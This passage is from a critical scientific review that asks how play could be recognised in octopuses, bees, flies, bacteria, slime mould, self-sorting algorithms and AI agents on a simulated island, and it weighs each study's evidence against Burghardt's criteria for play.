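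The octopuses ate the shrimp before they turned to the cap, and none of them played with the tube it came from, which also floated and had held the shrimp. This suggests that they weren't looking for more food. Misdirected prey-catching is harder to rule out. An octopus that grabs whatever drifts by could catch the cap half a dozen times, dropping it each time because it was inedible, without any wish to play. However, the octopuses sometimes held the cap for a few minutes, which seems longer than they would need to find out that it wasn't prey. Researchers could repeat the test without a current to bring the cap back within reach, so that an octopus that wanted to continue would have to fetch it.

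Boredom is another possible explanation. The keepers rotated Lego bricks, shells and live prey to prevent it, but they had no barer or richer tanks for comparison. Jarmoluk and Pelled suggest that personality matters, because the octopuses that played were often active by day and approached their handlers, while those that stayed in their dens did not play. But the octopuses that didn't play never had a loose cap, so nobody knows whether they would have played with one.

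### Bumblebees and wooden balls

The most careful study of play outside mammals and birds is *Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022). It investigated a behaviour seen in 2017, when researchers were training bees to roll balls for a reward. Between experiments, the researchers left balls in the tunnel connecting the hive to the food, and bees often walked over and rolled them on the way, although there was room to go round.

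The researchers built an arena in which a clear path led from the nest to a feeding area with unlimited sugar solution and pollen. On one side of the path were nine loose wooden balls, 15 millimetres across, and on the other were nine balls stuck to the floor. A bee could reach the food without touching any of them. The arena was open for three hours a day for 18 days. To exclude accidents, they counted a roll only if the bee approached the ball head-on, got on top of it and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds.

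The 45 bees rolled balls 910 times in all, from once to 117 times each. Before their first roll, they entered the two sides about equally often, visiting the loose balls 118 times and the fixed ones 99 times. Afterwards they visited the loose balls 1,467 times and the fixed ones 952 times. If the feeder is taken as the bee's goal, a bee that walked straight past the balls would search more efficiently than one that made these detours.

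Several ordinary bee activities might look like ball-rolling, and the design allowed the researchers to check for them:

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Looking for food | The balls never yielded any. After feeding at the feeders, 37 of the 45 bees still rolled balls on at least one more day. None bit a ball or probed it with its tongue. |
| Clearing the nest of clutter | The balls were well outside the nest and did not block the path. Bees rolled them in various directions, sometimes towards the path, and often carried on after reaching the outer wall. |
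| Mating | Males touched the loose balls 528 times without once exposing their genitals. They made 16 mating attempts, all with females. |
| Climbing on things | Fixed balls are at least as easy to climb, but after their first roll bees went to the loose ones more. |

The last of these is the least certain, because bees still visited the fixed balls hundreds of times. They may be attracted to balls in general, and more so to balls that move.

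Rolling differs from foraging in how it changes with age. Bees rolled most when they were three to seven days out of the pupa, and as females got older they foraged more but rolled less. The early peak might only have reflected the novelty of the balls, so in a second experiment the researchers gave 13 bees no more than three days old and 33 bees more than ten days old access to loose balls for ten days. The young bees averaged 11 rolls each and the older ones 4, so novelty alone can't explain the peak. In the first experiment, rolling also increased for several days before it declined. Galpayage Dona and colleagues compare this with the children in Hutt's study, whose investigation of the box declined from the start while their play with it increased.

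The bees did not roll balls faster with experience, although they do get faster at handling flowers. The researchers took this as a sign that rolling has no goal. It also counts against the idea that the bees enjoyed their own progress, but speed is a poor measure of skill in an animal that may not be in a hurry. Rolling could still benefit the bees later in life. The parts of a bumblebee's brain that process sensory information and form memories change most in the first week of adult life, about when rolling peaks, but nobody has shown that one affects the other.

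Males kept a ball rolling for 4.8 seconds on average, and females for 1.7. Males don't collect food for the colony, and the arena had no young queens for them to court, so the researchers suggest that they had more free time. Burghardt's surplus resource theory would predict the same.

### Choosing a colour without seeing a ball

A third experiment tested whether rolling is rewarding. Forty-two female bees had to walk through a yellow or blue chamber to reach the food. The researchers swapped the chambers every 20 minutes to give each bee equal access to both. Only one colour of chamber ever contained balls. After two days, each bee chose between the two chambers, which were now empty, freshly cleaned with alcohol and fitted with baffles so that a bee could not see or smell a ball before choosing.

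The bees tended to choose the colour where they had found balls. They also strongly preferred yellow, so the effect of the balls has to be judged by how far they shifted the bees' choices. In the study's statistical model, the odds of choosing yellow were about 5.5 times as high for bees that had found balls in the yellow chamber as for those that had found them in the blue one. With only 42 bees this estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 24.

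This is the best evidence that the bees rolled balls willingly, because they chose when no ball was present, so the choice can't have been a reflex set off by the sight or feel of one. But the other chamber had been empty, so the bees may have preferred a place with things in it, whether or not the things rolled. The first experiment makes this less likely, since bees there favoured loose balls over fixed ones, but putting fixed balls in the other chamber would have settled the question.

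The bees were kept indoors, and the researchers admit that they can't rule out a lack of stimulation as the reason for the rolling. That would not necessarily stop it from counting as play, because Burghardt's criteria allow for mild boredom, such as that of a bored child playing with a ball. Rolling would not qualify if boredom had made it repetitive, like the pacing of a caged bear, but the rolls lasted from 0.4 to 31 seconds and followed wandering paths. The study leaves open whether bumblebees ever play in the wild.

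### Fruit flies on a carousel

Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, gave fruit flies the chance to ride a carousel. Leipzig University (2025) reports that the researchers put 190 flies, one at a time, under a glass dome about a centimetre high with a small rotating platform, and filmed each for 3 to 14 days. Many flies avoided the platform, but others visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. Riding takes hardly any effort, so it is harder to explain as practice than rolling a ball, which takes some effort and might exercise a bee.

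The flies that kept returning to the carousel rarely got onto it by accident. The dome was too low for flying, and the researchers could tell from the films whether a fly had walked on or had jumped on in an uncoordinated way. The flies were apparently attracted by the movement rather than by something else about the spot, because when the researchers used two carousels that turned alternately, flies followed the rotation from one to the other.

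Neither control rules out a simple sensory reward. A fly may like being spun as it likes sugar. Triphan and colleagues propose that flies seek the sensation because it is useful. A moving animal has to distinguish sensations caused by its own movement from those caused by the outside world, and being carried round provides clear examples of the latter. On this hypothesis, riding would improve the fly's sense of its own body and would therefore be a form of exploration, in which the fly explores itself. The team's project page at Leipzig University describes a plan to test whether males that have used a carousel are better at courtship. A more direct test would be to see whether flies tire of a carousel that always turns at the same speed and return when the speed changes, since they could learn something only from the new speed.

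Flies also handle balls. *Object learning* (Huetteroth, 2025) comments on a study in which flies learned to prefer stationary balls. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (Harvard FAS), whose neuroscientists did the study, reports that the preference weakened when they silenced a particular group of brain cells. By Hutt's distinction, the behaviour looks more like exploration than play, although the Harvard article calls it playful. The flies were finding out what the balls do, and it is useful for a fly to know what it can safely stand on. Flies and bees can therefore push balls about for different reasons, which we could not identify from film alone.

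### The spiders that practised mating

Reviews of play in invertebrates often include the spider *Anelosimus studiosus*, whose males guard immature females and go through mock matings with them while they wait. As the journalist Susan Milius describes it, the male drums on the web without first loading his sex organs with sperm, and if the female adopts a cooperative posture, he moves into something like a mating position. *Non-conceptive sexual behavior in spiders* (Pruitt, Burghardt and Riechert, 2011) classed this as play. It reported that males of the aggressive type did it more if they were in good condition, and that it made males worse at winning contests for females.

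No retraction notice for the paper has come to light, but there is good reason not to rely on it. McMaster University's *Research Integrity*, a summary of official findings, lists eight other papers in which a hearings committee found research misconduct by the first author, Jonathan Pruitt, including fabrication or falsification in at least six. One of the eight, *Spider aggressiveness determines the bidirectional consequences of host–inquiline interactions* (Keiser and Pruitt, 2013), was about the same species, and the journal has retracted it. The University of Tennessee has also withdrawn Pruitt's doctoral thesis, which was about this spider too.

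The committee's findings concern Pruitt, not Burghardt or Riechert, and they do not show that anything in the play paper is false. Someone else could repeat the observations fairly easily. Until then, the case for play in invertebrates is better made without the spiders. Interpreting mock mating as play was doubtful anyway, because Pruitt and colleagues thought both partners gained useful experience from it, and a male that courts a female he is guarding may already be doing something functional.

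### Where "voluntary" and "at ease" lose their tests

A moth circling a porch light keeps returning and gets nothing for it, even though it may be well fed. Hardly anyone would call this play, since the moth seems unable to help it, but a fly on a carousel might be unable to help it either. Treating the two differently requires a test of "voluntary" that does not depend on how the animal looks to an observer.

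A test for play should give the animal an easy way to avoid the activity, as the bees and flies had, but this is not enough, because the moth can also fly away. A stricter test is whether the animal will learn or work to get access to the activity when it is out of sight. The bees passed this test when they chose a colour. Flies could face a similar test with a smell that marks the way to a moving carousel. For fish, Eisenbeiser and colleagues suggest a waterproof button that turns on the laser when pressed with the snout. The cichlids and octopuses returned to their toys unprompted, but nobody has yet tested whether they will learn or work to get one.

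Showing that an animal is "at ease" is harder. In mammals, researchers can cause mild stress and see whether play stops. Galpayage Dona and colleagues cite captive macaques that handled stones less after a medical examination or in cold weather, and tickled rats chirp less under bright lights. In the bee experiments, the researchers removed likely sources of stress, such as hunger and handling, and watched for defensive buzzing. This was reasonable, but it shows only that the bees had no obvious cause for distress. The octopus researchers used a welfare checklist. Skin colour might have been a more immediate sign of mood, but it was not consistent during play, when two of the octopuses were mottled and the third was a uniform pale brown.

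There is a better measure of stress for bees. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* describes experiments in which bees learned the meaning of certain signals and then met an ambiguous one. Bees that had experienced a simulated predator attack responded to it more warily, and bees that had just received an unexpected treat responded more readily. Some critics think this reflects motivation rather than mood, but either would serve as a sign of stress here. An experimenter could shake some bees, confirm that they had become wary, and let them into the arena with the balls. If they rolled the balls at least as much as calm bees did, that would count against the claim that rolling is play.

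The flies are a borderline case. Each one lived alone for days under a dome too low to fly in. The bee researchers avoided isolating their animals because they thought it might stress them. Isolation may not bother a fruit fly, but without a measure of stress in flies, nobody can tell whether the ones on the carousel were enjoying themselves or coping with confinement, since the films would look the same either way.

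The criteria can therefore be applied to animals only distantly related to mammals, at least if the animal can learn to associate a cue with its play and an experimenter can measure how calm it is. Bumblebees meet both conditions, although nobody has reported measuring their calm together with ball-rolling. For an organism that meets neither condition, "voluntary" means only that nothing visible forced it to act, and "at ease" means only that it had been fed. Almost any organism that moves around in a dish with plenty of food would then meet the criteria.

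## Whether cells, molecular networks and algorithms explore or play

Levin asked, "How do you know if an unconventional system is playing?" in the round-table discussion where he called exploration and play the missing half of cognition. In Thoughtforms Life's recording, he says that we know what creative play looks like in mammals and birds but are terrible at detecting it in anything less familiar.

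Levin's example was a group of cells that biologists had moved from an embryo to a dish. Cells in a time-lapse film of an embryo are plainly building a body, but those in the dish move around with no visible result. Levin could not say whether they were failing to build something or enjoying themselves. He compared biologists to aliens who pick up old broadcasts of the Three Stooges and football games and wonder whether anyone in them is doing anything.

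The cells could also be doing neither, like the wheels of a car that keep turning after it is lifted off the road. Exploration and play require different evidence. If a cell is exploring, its later movements should depend on what it has come across. If it is playing, some of its movement should be of no present use to it and should also meet the other four criteria for play.

One participant, a musician who used to keep ants, thought an observer must first understand what the organism is trying to do. That is feasible for a bacterium, but harder for cells in an arrangement that has never existed before. Nautilus' *The Biologist Blowing Our Minds* describes how Levin's team isolated skin cells from a frog embryo and grew them. The cells assembled into a "xenobot" that swam around like a pond microbe and sometimes swept loose skin cells into piles, which became xenobots too. Evolution never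 selected xenobots for anything, so observers have no list of needs that the swimming might serve.

### How a bacterium looks for food

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims with several helical filaments called flagella. *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments* and *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis* describe its search, which goes like this:

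1. All the motors turn anticlockwise. The flagella wind into a bundle and push the cell forward in a nearly straight line, at about 20 micrometres a second. This "run" lasts about a second on average.
2. One or more motors reverse. Their flagella leave the bundle, and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second.
3. The motors turn anticlockwise again, and the cell runs in a new direction, which is partly random.
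4. If the concentration of food has been rising during a run, the next tumble tends to come later.

The last step requires a short memory. According to *Run-and-tumble particles learning chemotaxis*, the cell compares concentrations over time, and can do so when a volume its own size contains about three molecules. Experiments do not support the assumption in some models that each tumble erases this memory, as Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011) point out in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*.

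With no food to follow, a bacterium swims nearly two millimetres in 100 seconds but typically ends up only about a quarter of a millimetre from where it started, in a random direction. If runs towards food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last one second, each pair of runs brings the cell about 10 micrometres closer, although it never chooses a direction.

The cell's movements count as exploration because they gather information about a place and the cell uses it. They also serve an evident need, and *Biological noise to get a sense of direction* describes bacteria as exploring in search of food. But nothing suggests that bacteria want information for its own sake. A bacterium extends a run when conditions improve, not when it is heading somewhere unfamiliar.

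A bacterium in a dish with the same amount of food everywhere is harder to classify. It keeps running and tumbling although it is fed, nothing forces it to move, and moving leads to nothing better. It also repeats the movement with variation. The third criterion counts against calling this play, because the swimming has the same form as the search for food. The one-second average for a run comes from uniform water of this kind. The bacterium seems to be running its ordinary search where there is nothing better to find. A dolphin that blew its usual fishing bubbles with no fish around would be doing much the same, but one that swims through rings has changed the behaviour.

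### A slime mould avoids its own trail

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei, large enough to see without a microscope. It pumps fluid back and forth through a network of tubes by squeezing them rhythmically. Food makes the nearest parts squeeze faster, and the cell grows towards it.

*Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* divides the slime mould's foraging into two phases. The cell first spreads outwards in all directions, then withdraws the branches that found nothing and widens the tubes that carry nutrients. The slime it leaves behind may also mark where it has been, so that it avoids searching the same ground twice.

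A slime mould that avoids its own trail comes closer to seeking information than anything *E. coli* does. It favours places it hasn't tried, whether or not it has detected food there. Lehman and Stanley's robots similarly had more success when they were selected for ending up somewhere new. But the slime mould needn't represent those places as unknown, since simply avoiding its own slime would have the same effect, and its search still serves an obvious need.

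The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* attributes decision-making, memory and learning to the slime mould, but notes that it operates on very different scales of time and size from ours. *Stepwise slime mould growth as a template for urban design* reports that the slime mould grows between a millimetre and a centimetre an hour. At that speed it would advance less than two millimetres in ten minutes, the length of one of Hutt's sessions with the box, and an observer could easily miss play. For the study of play, a well-fed slime mould that kept returning to an empty branch would be more interesting than one that solved another maze.

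### Numbers that sort themselves

Whenever a cell does something unexpected, a critic can attribute it to a mechanism that nobody has found yet. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) tried to rule out this explanation by studying the short programs that computer science students learn for putting numbers in order.

Each of 100 numbers in a row ran its own rule, whereas normally one controller moves them all. A number with the "bubble" rule swaps places with either neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. A number with the "insertion" rule moves left past any larger numbers, but only once everything to its left is in order. A number with the "selection" rule has a target place, at first the leftmost, and swaps with the number there if that number is larger. If not, the target shifts one place to the right. All three rules sorted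 the row, with averages of about 2,450 swaps for bubble, 2,480 for insertion and 1,100 for selection.

The researchers then damaged some of the numbers and counted an error wherever a number was smaller than the one before it. Some damaged numbers could not start a swap, but other numbers could still move them. With one, two or three of these, the bubble rule left 0, 0.8 and 2.6 errors on average, and the selection rule left 2.2, 4.4 and 13.2. When the damaged numbers could not move at all, the selection rule did better, leaving 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9 errors, while the bubble rule left 1.9, 3.7 and 5.4. In every case the self-sorting numbers made fewer errors than the ordinary program with one controller.

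Selection sort works around damage because a number whose place is blocked can jump to the next one. Bubble sort swaps only neighbours, so no number can get past one that is stuck, and each side of the row is sorted separately. The error count can understate how bad the result is. The row 7 8 9 5 1 2 3, with the 5 stuck, has only two errors (9 before 5 and 5 before 1), but every other number is on the wrong side of the 5.

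Zhang and colleagues also found that a row sometimes became less orderly before it improved. They call this delayed gratification and compare it with James's Romeo, who will move away from Juliet to get round a wall. They measured it by dividing the order a row gained after a setback by the order it had lost. Under the bubble rule, this ratio rose from 0.24 with no damaged numbers to 0.37 with three, and under the insertion rule it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. It showed no clear trend under the selection rule.

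However, bubble and insertion never move away from the goal if distance from it is measured by counting every pair of numbers in the wrong order. Each swap corrects one such pair and creates no new ones. A shuffled row of 100 has 2,475 such pairs on average, almost exactly the number of swaps the two rules needed. The setbacks appear only because the study's measure compares each number with its neighbour. For example, the row 3 4 1 2 has one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 3 1 4 2, which has two, although the row is now closer to being sorted. On this evidence, numbers that follow either rule are more like James's iron filings than like Romeo.

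### Why numbers with the same rule gather

Levin was most interested in a finding from rows in which a random half of the numbers followed one rule and the rest followed another. The researchers tracked the share of neighbours that followed the same rule. This share starts at about 0.5 and has to end there, because the final order depends only on the numbers' values. In between it rose, although neither rule refers to which rule a number follows. As a control, the researchers gave the numbers two labels but the same rule.

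| Rules in the row | Highest share of matching neighbours | Highest share in the control | When the mixed row peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% of the way through |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

The right comparison is with the controls, not 0.5, because a share that fluctuates by chance will peak above its average. With only 99 neighbouring pairs, it could easily pass 0.6 at some point in a run. The clustering that needs explaining is therefore the excess over the controls, which is 0.04 to 0.12.

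Levin suggested that the numbers might, in effect, be avoiding surprise, because a neighbour that follows the same rule is easier to predict. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms proposed the same explanation in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Mark Solms and Michael Levin discuss explicit and implicit behavioral drives*. Friston was sympathetic, but in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms* he cautioned that his free energy principle, the basis of active inference, is "just a description" of anything that organises itself. If so, the principle can't establish whether the numbers gather because similar neighbours are easier to predict or for some other reason.

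The simpler explanation is that the rules differ in speed. Numbers with a faster rule reach their part of the row first and sit together until the slower ones arrive and separate them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with rows containing ten copies of each value from 1 to 10, where clusters could last because equal numbers can stand in any order. Clusters lasted to the end when selection was one of the two rules, with a share of 0.65 to 0.71, but not when bubble and insertion were mixed. Bubble and insertion are about equally fast and selection is much faster, so the researchers concluded that speed could explain the clustering.

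A small calculation supports them. Suppose the faster numbers always settle at the front of their block of ten equal values. Each block then has five fast numbers followed by five slow ones, and about 80% of neighbours are of the same kind, even with no rule that groups numbers by kind. Bubble and insertion numbers might cluster slightly at first because bubble numbers start moving at once, while many insertion numbers have to wait.

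Levin told Solms that the numbers clustered even more when values could repeat, but the published figures hardly support this. Peak clustering rose from 0.69 to 0.71 for selection and insertion, but fell from 0.72 to 0.69 for bubble and selection and from 0.65 to 0.63 for bubble and insertion.

No single number can prefer neighbours that follow its own rule, because its next move would be the same if a neighbour were replaced by one with the same value but a different rule. The row as a whole might still have clustering as a goal in the sense that a thermostat has a goal, and the researchers suggest that it may aim for a particular level. One could test this by reassigning the rules at random halfway through and seeing whether clustering climbs back to its earlier peak. If only speed matters, it should climb less, because there is less sorting left to do.

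In the online post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim passes on an objection by Brett Hall of the podcast TokCast. Hall argues that giving each number its own rule creates a different system from the familiar algorithm. He is right, so the clustering is not a hidden ability of ordinary sorting programs, but it is still a real effect that nobody wrote into the rules.

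Calling this clustering play would be a mistake, though. It meets the criterion of not being fully functional, because it contributes nothing to the sorting, but the heat the computer gives off meets that criterion too. The criteria that play be voluntary and begin in a relaxed state don't apply, because a number can't choose whether to follow its rule and can't be hungry or relaxed.

### Software that explores gene networks

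Levin said in the round-table discussion that his team found the clustering only because he thought to look for it, and that there were probably a thousand other things nobody had thought of. Researchers have used curiosity-driven programs to automate part of this kind of search, looking for unexpected behaviour in computer models of gene networks. In these networks, genes and proteins raise or lower one another's activity until the network settles into a steady state.

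The program first tries random starting levels and records where the network settles. Then it picks a target state, uses its records to choose starting levels that might lead there, and records the actual result, whether or not it hit the target. In 432 test cases from 30 models, this method found a wider range of steady states in about 290 runs than random trials found in 900.

The researchers also disturbed the networks with noise, sudden pushes and barriers. Many of the networks still reached the same steady state, sometimes by a winding route, so by the thermostat's standard that state was a goal.

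In this work, the program explores, not the network. The program chooses targets, records results and changes what it tries next. The network settles in the same state whenever it starts from the same levels, however often the program has run it before. The same confusion could arise with living cells. If a biologist tries a hundred chemicals on a dish of cells and gets a hundred different responses, the biologist has been exploring, not the cells. Programs like this could still find odd behaviour worth testing for play.

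### Two doubts about playful cells

One speaker in the discussion, apparently Friston, doubted that a single cell could be curious. The transcript doesn't label him, but Levin calls on "Carl" before the remarks and thanks "Carl" afterwards, and the speaker uses the vocabulary of active inference as his own.

His argument concerns the boundary through which a system senses and acts, which the theory calls a Markov blanket. A simple cell has one boundary, and its interior has direct access to what the cell does. In a layered system such as a brain, the deepest parts have no direct access to the outer boundary. He said that a system behaves as if it were planning ahead to maximise its information gain only when its deepest parts lack this access.

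The bacterium fits this account, since it reacts to changes it has already encountered and never takes a detour to find something out. But cells may not all be this shallow, because they have inner compartments and layers of gene regulation. The speaker also gave multicellular organisms as examples of deep systems, so his argument does not rule out curious tissues or xenobots. The argument also applies only to play that seeks information, whereas the children Hutt studied kept playing when they had little left to learn.

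An experimenter could test the claim with a slime mould by hiding food in one of two arms of a maze and placing a chemical in a side branch to indicate which arm holds the food. If the cell visited the side branch when the food's position varied, and stopped when the food was always in the same arm, it would be doing what the speaker thinks a single cell cannot do. If it never visited, it might just have failed to learn what the chemical meant.

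The other doubt, apparently raised by Agüera y Arcas, was about the observer. He said that when we see a worm "doing something fun" and call it play, we may be showing a useful kind of empathy. The worm may or may not feel pleasure.

The warning is fair for films of cells, especially speeded-up ones, in which almost anything looks lively. But it is an argument only against relying on how a behaviour looks. The finding that bees preferred the colour of the place where they had met the balls did not depend on how the researchers felt about the bees.

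### What each criterion would require of a cell

The participant called Jacob separated three aspects of human play: how unpredictable the behaviour looks, the safe conditions that allow it, and what the player is trying to do. Biologists can measure the first two in a cell. The third is much harder to measure because we can't ask a cell about it, but Burghardt's criteria suggest some indirect tests.

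A biologist could test whether a behaviour is fully functional by comparing cells that perform it with cells that can't. For example, they could grow well-fed *E. coli* in a uniform dish alongside a strain with disabled motors. If the swimmers grew and survived no better, swimming wouldn't benefit them there. It would be harder to show that a xenobot's piling up of loose cells is not fully functional, since the piles turn into more xenobots.

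A test of whether a cell does something for its own sake could follow the one for bees. One chamber would contain loose beads and the other fixed beads, and each chamber would have a different harmless chemical. The cell would later choose between the two chemicals with no beads present. A slime mould might manage this if it can learn to associate a chemical with the type of beads. *E. coli* almost certainly could not, because its memory covers only the recent past.

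The form of a movement is easier to study. Biologists could film the same kind of cell when it is hungry and following food, and again when it is fed and has nothing to follow. If a computer could not tell the two sets of tracks apart, the fed cell would probably just be searching out of habit. Exaggerated turns or missing steps in the fed cell's tracks would be more interesting.

Repetition with variation is the easiest criterion to meet by accident. The lengths of *E. coli*'s runs vary as they would if each run ended at random, with the same chance of ending at every moment. A cell's movements should therefore count as varied only if they differ from those of a simulated cell whose runs end this way. A cell that returned to the same bead and handled it differently each time would meet the criterion.

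To test the last criterion, a biologist could measure the activity of genes that cells switch on under stress. A simpler test would be to starve the cells in Levin's dish mildly, since hunger should increase foraging and suppress play. If they moved around more, they were probably looking for food. If they stopped, their earlier movement might have been play, or they might only have been saving energy.

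An experimenter could also hold fed cells still for a few hours and then release them. If they moved more than cells that had been free all along, and more still after longer confinement, they would seem to be making up for lost movement, as animals make up for lost play. But they may also move more because they have more fuel left after being kept still. Spencer explained play as surplus energy, and that explanation could well be right for a single cell.

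## What AI agents do when given no task

Experimenters can run an AI agent without a task, start a dozen copies from the same state, and later erase a single item from one copy's memory to see what it can no longer do. They can feed a rat so that it doesn't need to look for food, but they can't erase one specific thing it has learned. Experiments with AI agents can therefore test whether an agent plays when nobody has asked anything of it, and whether what it learns that way is useful.

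### One game for adults, children and agents

Many AI agents learn only from rewards, so an agent given no task may still be given a reward. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compared such agents with people in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft in which players explore a grid, cut trees, mine stone, make tools and try to stay alive. Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes. A video explained the buttons, but nobody told them the aim of the game, and the screen showed no score.

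The agents played for a million steps. One kind earned reward for encountering varied situations, with variety measured by entropy. Another earned reward for moving from familiar to unfamiliar situations, as a stand-in for information gain. A third earned reward for staying alive and for achievements on a list built into the game, such as collecting wood. Neither the people nor the first two kinds of agent were given this list.

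Adults explored best, beating both kinds of curious agent on all five measures of exploration and the children on four. The agents rewarded for achievements matched the adults only on the average number of achievements per life, which was close to what they were rewarded for. Agents needed over 100 times as many actions as people to do equally well. Prior experience explains some of the gap, since most of the children and just over half of the adults had played Minecraft.

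Entropy and empowerment both predicted how many achievements a person reached. Empowerment measures how much a player's choice of action determines what happens next. If four actions reliably lead to four different results, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and if nothing the player does makes any difference, it is 0. Information gain did not predict achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this is because a player can gain plenty of information by trying every button everywhere, even though most buttons do nothing.

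The way the researchers measured entropy and empowerment partly produced this result, so it is weaker evidence than it seems against theories that explain exploration by information gain. They defined a situation by what the player was facing and carrying. A player who makes a pickaxe earns an achievement and also enters new situations, which tends to raise entropy. Total empowerment is a sum over situations, so it tends to rise too. The designers also chose the achievements, so a child who happily walked round a lake for 20 minutes would have scored badly.

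Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, the share of remarks that stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", correlated strongly with achievements (0.8), while the share of questions did not. The sample is very small, but the result fits Chu and colleagues' idea that a goal gives thinking a structure, even when nobody has supplied the goal.

### Thirteen agents on an island

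The curious agents in Crafter had no task, but their designers still decided what would count as rewarding. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) specified neither a task nor a reward. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, on the model Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it a body on a simulated island. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest called the Spire. The agent received a written list of objects and their positions, and could walk, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them.

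Thirteen agents started from the same state and ran for 30 hours each. The first message to each was "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic request to go on "doing whatever you want to do". Every hour, the researchers restored the island and restarted the agent, which kept only its own files, including a diary and a file of things it had learned.

They soon went different ways. Eight climbed the Spire, one of them only in its last hour, and four built towers of ten blocks or more. Cloos and colleagues found four signatures of play in what the agents did:

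- **Rules of their own.** One agent put eight cubes round a monument and set out to hop from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** Another laid out a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, checking its notes for shapes it had not yet made.
- **Make-believe.** A third arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four in the afternoon, stood where the hour hand should be.
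- **Goals held lightly, and activity for its own sake.** The same agent recorded 50 rounds of juggling, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds, although a single throw needs about 2.6 seconds to come down. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

The juggling is the weakest evidence that the agents did things for their own sake, because a programming assistant should check a suspicious result anyway. Their building is better evidence, because they kept at it even though they knew the next restart would erase everything they had built.

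The signatures omit Burghardt's requirement that the animal be at ease, which has no obvious meaning for an agent that can't be hungry. It is also unclear how voluntary the activity was, because a message prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Agents could still decline, and some did, repeatedly answering the message with a single full stop and doing nothing on the island. The restarts also contributed to the variety, since agents left running for several hours became less active and often fell into idling loops.

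### What they learned there

Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 agents four tasks, each with an hour on a fresh island. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to 13 agents that had never been on an island. Both groups used the same model, so any difference had to come from the files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
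| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar, and every agent beat 4 blocks |

Twelve cubes are enough to build only two towers of five cubes each. To build a third, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard enough produces new blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other three tasks did not change.

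Another agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump. The researchers didn't know their simulated island allowed this, because an AI model had added the effect while writing the simulator's code. Without its notes on the trick, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, rather than one minute. But it got more objects onto the Spire, presumably because it went back to carrying them up.

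Some of what the agents wrote down was wrong. One wrote that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this note, the agent built taller towers. They ran each version of an agent five times per task, but they chose only three agents for these deletions, so the results show that notes can help or harm an agent, but not how often they do.

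The tests show that agents learned from their time on the island, but they don't separate the effect of play from that of other experience. The comparison group had spent no time there, and an agent told to study the island's physics for 30 hours might have done even better. The researchers class the most useful techniques as experiments, a separate category from sports and drawing. The agent that drew figures for 25 hours never stepped onto a platform. Early on, it had noted that jumping was useless for climbing and advised itself not to waste time on it. It resembles the boy in Hutt's study who started a game too soon and never found the buzzer.

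A third group with 30 hours of assigned study would make the comparison fairer. If the agents left to themselves did better on tasks that neither group had expected, that would be good evidence that free activity is valuable. Such a result would not be absurd, since novelty search beat searching directly for the goal in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze.

### How much the set-up explains

An obvious objection is that the researchers asked for this behaviour, since a file told each agent that it was "naturally curious", got bored easily and loved exploring. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full description to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building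 a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern on the ground.

The description was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, and Opus 4.7 apparently didn't need it. But the five agents that didn't get the description still received the automatic message, and their memory files came with advice to record techniques and note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. That advice could well encourage experiments, but it hardly explains why an agent laid out Orion in blocks.

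A second objection concerns the scoring. Claude Opus 5 rated the playfulness of the agents, and scored those running on Opus 4.7 about five times as high as those running on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Anthropic makes all three. The researchers removed the models' names from the transcripts, gave the judge examples of human play, and instructed it to count only what an agent did on the island. But the transcripts still contained pages of playful talk that could have influenced the ratings. The totals also grew with the number of episodes, so a busier agent could score higher without playing any differently. Opus 4.7 also produced the lists of activities, including those for the agents without the description. Human ratings of the replays would be a useful check. The number of towers and the effects of the deletions don't depend on a judge's idea of play.

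The hardest objection to answer is that these models learned from human writing, which is full of play. The agents surely didn't invent basketball, bowling or the Big Dipper. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new to the agents and they learned things there that helped them later.

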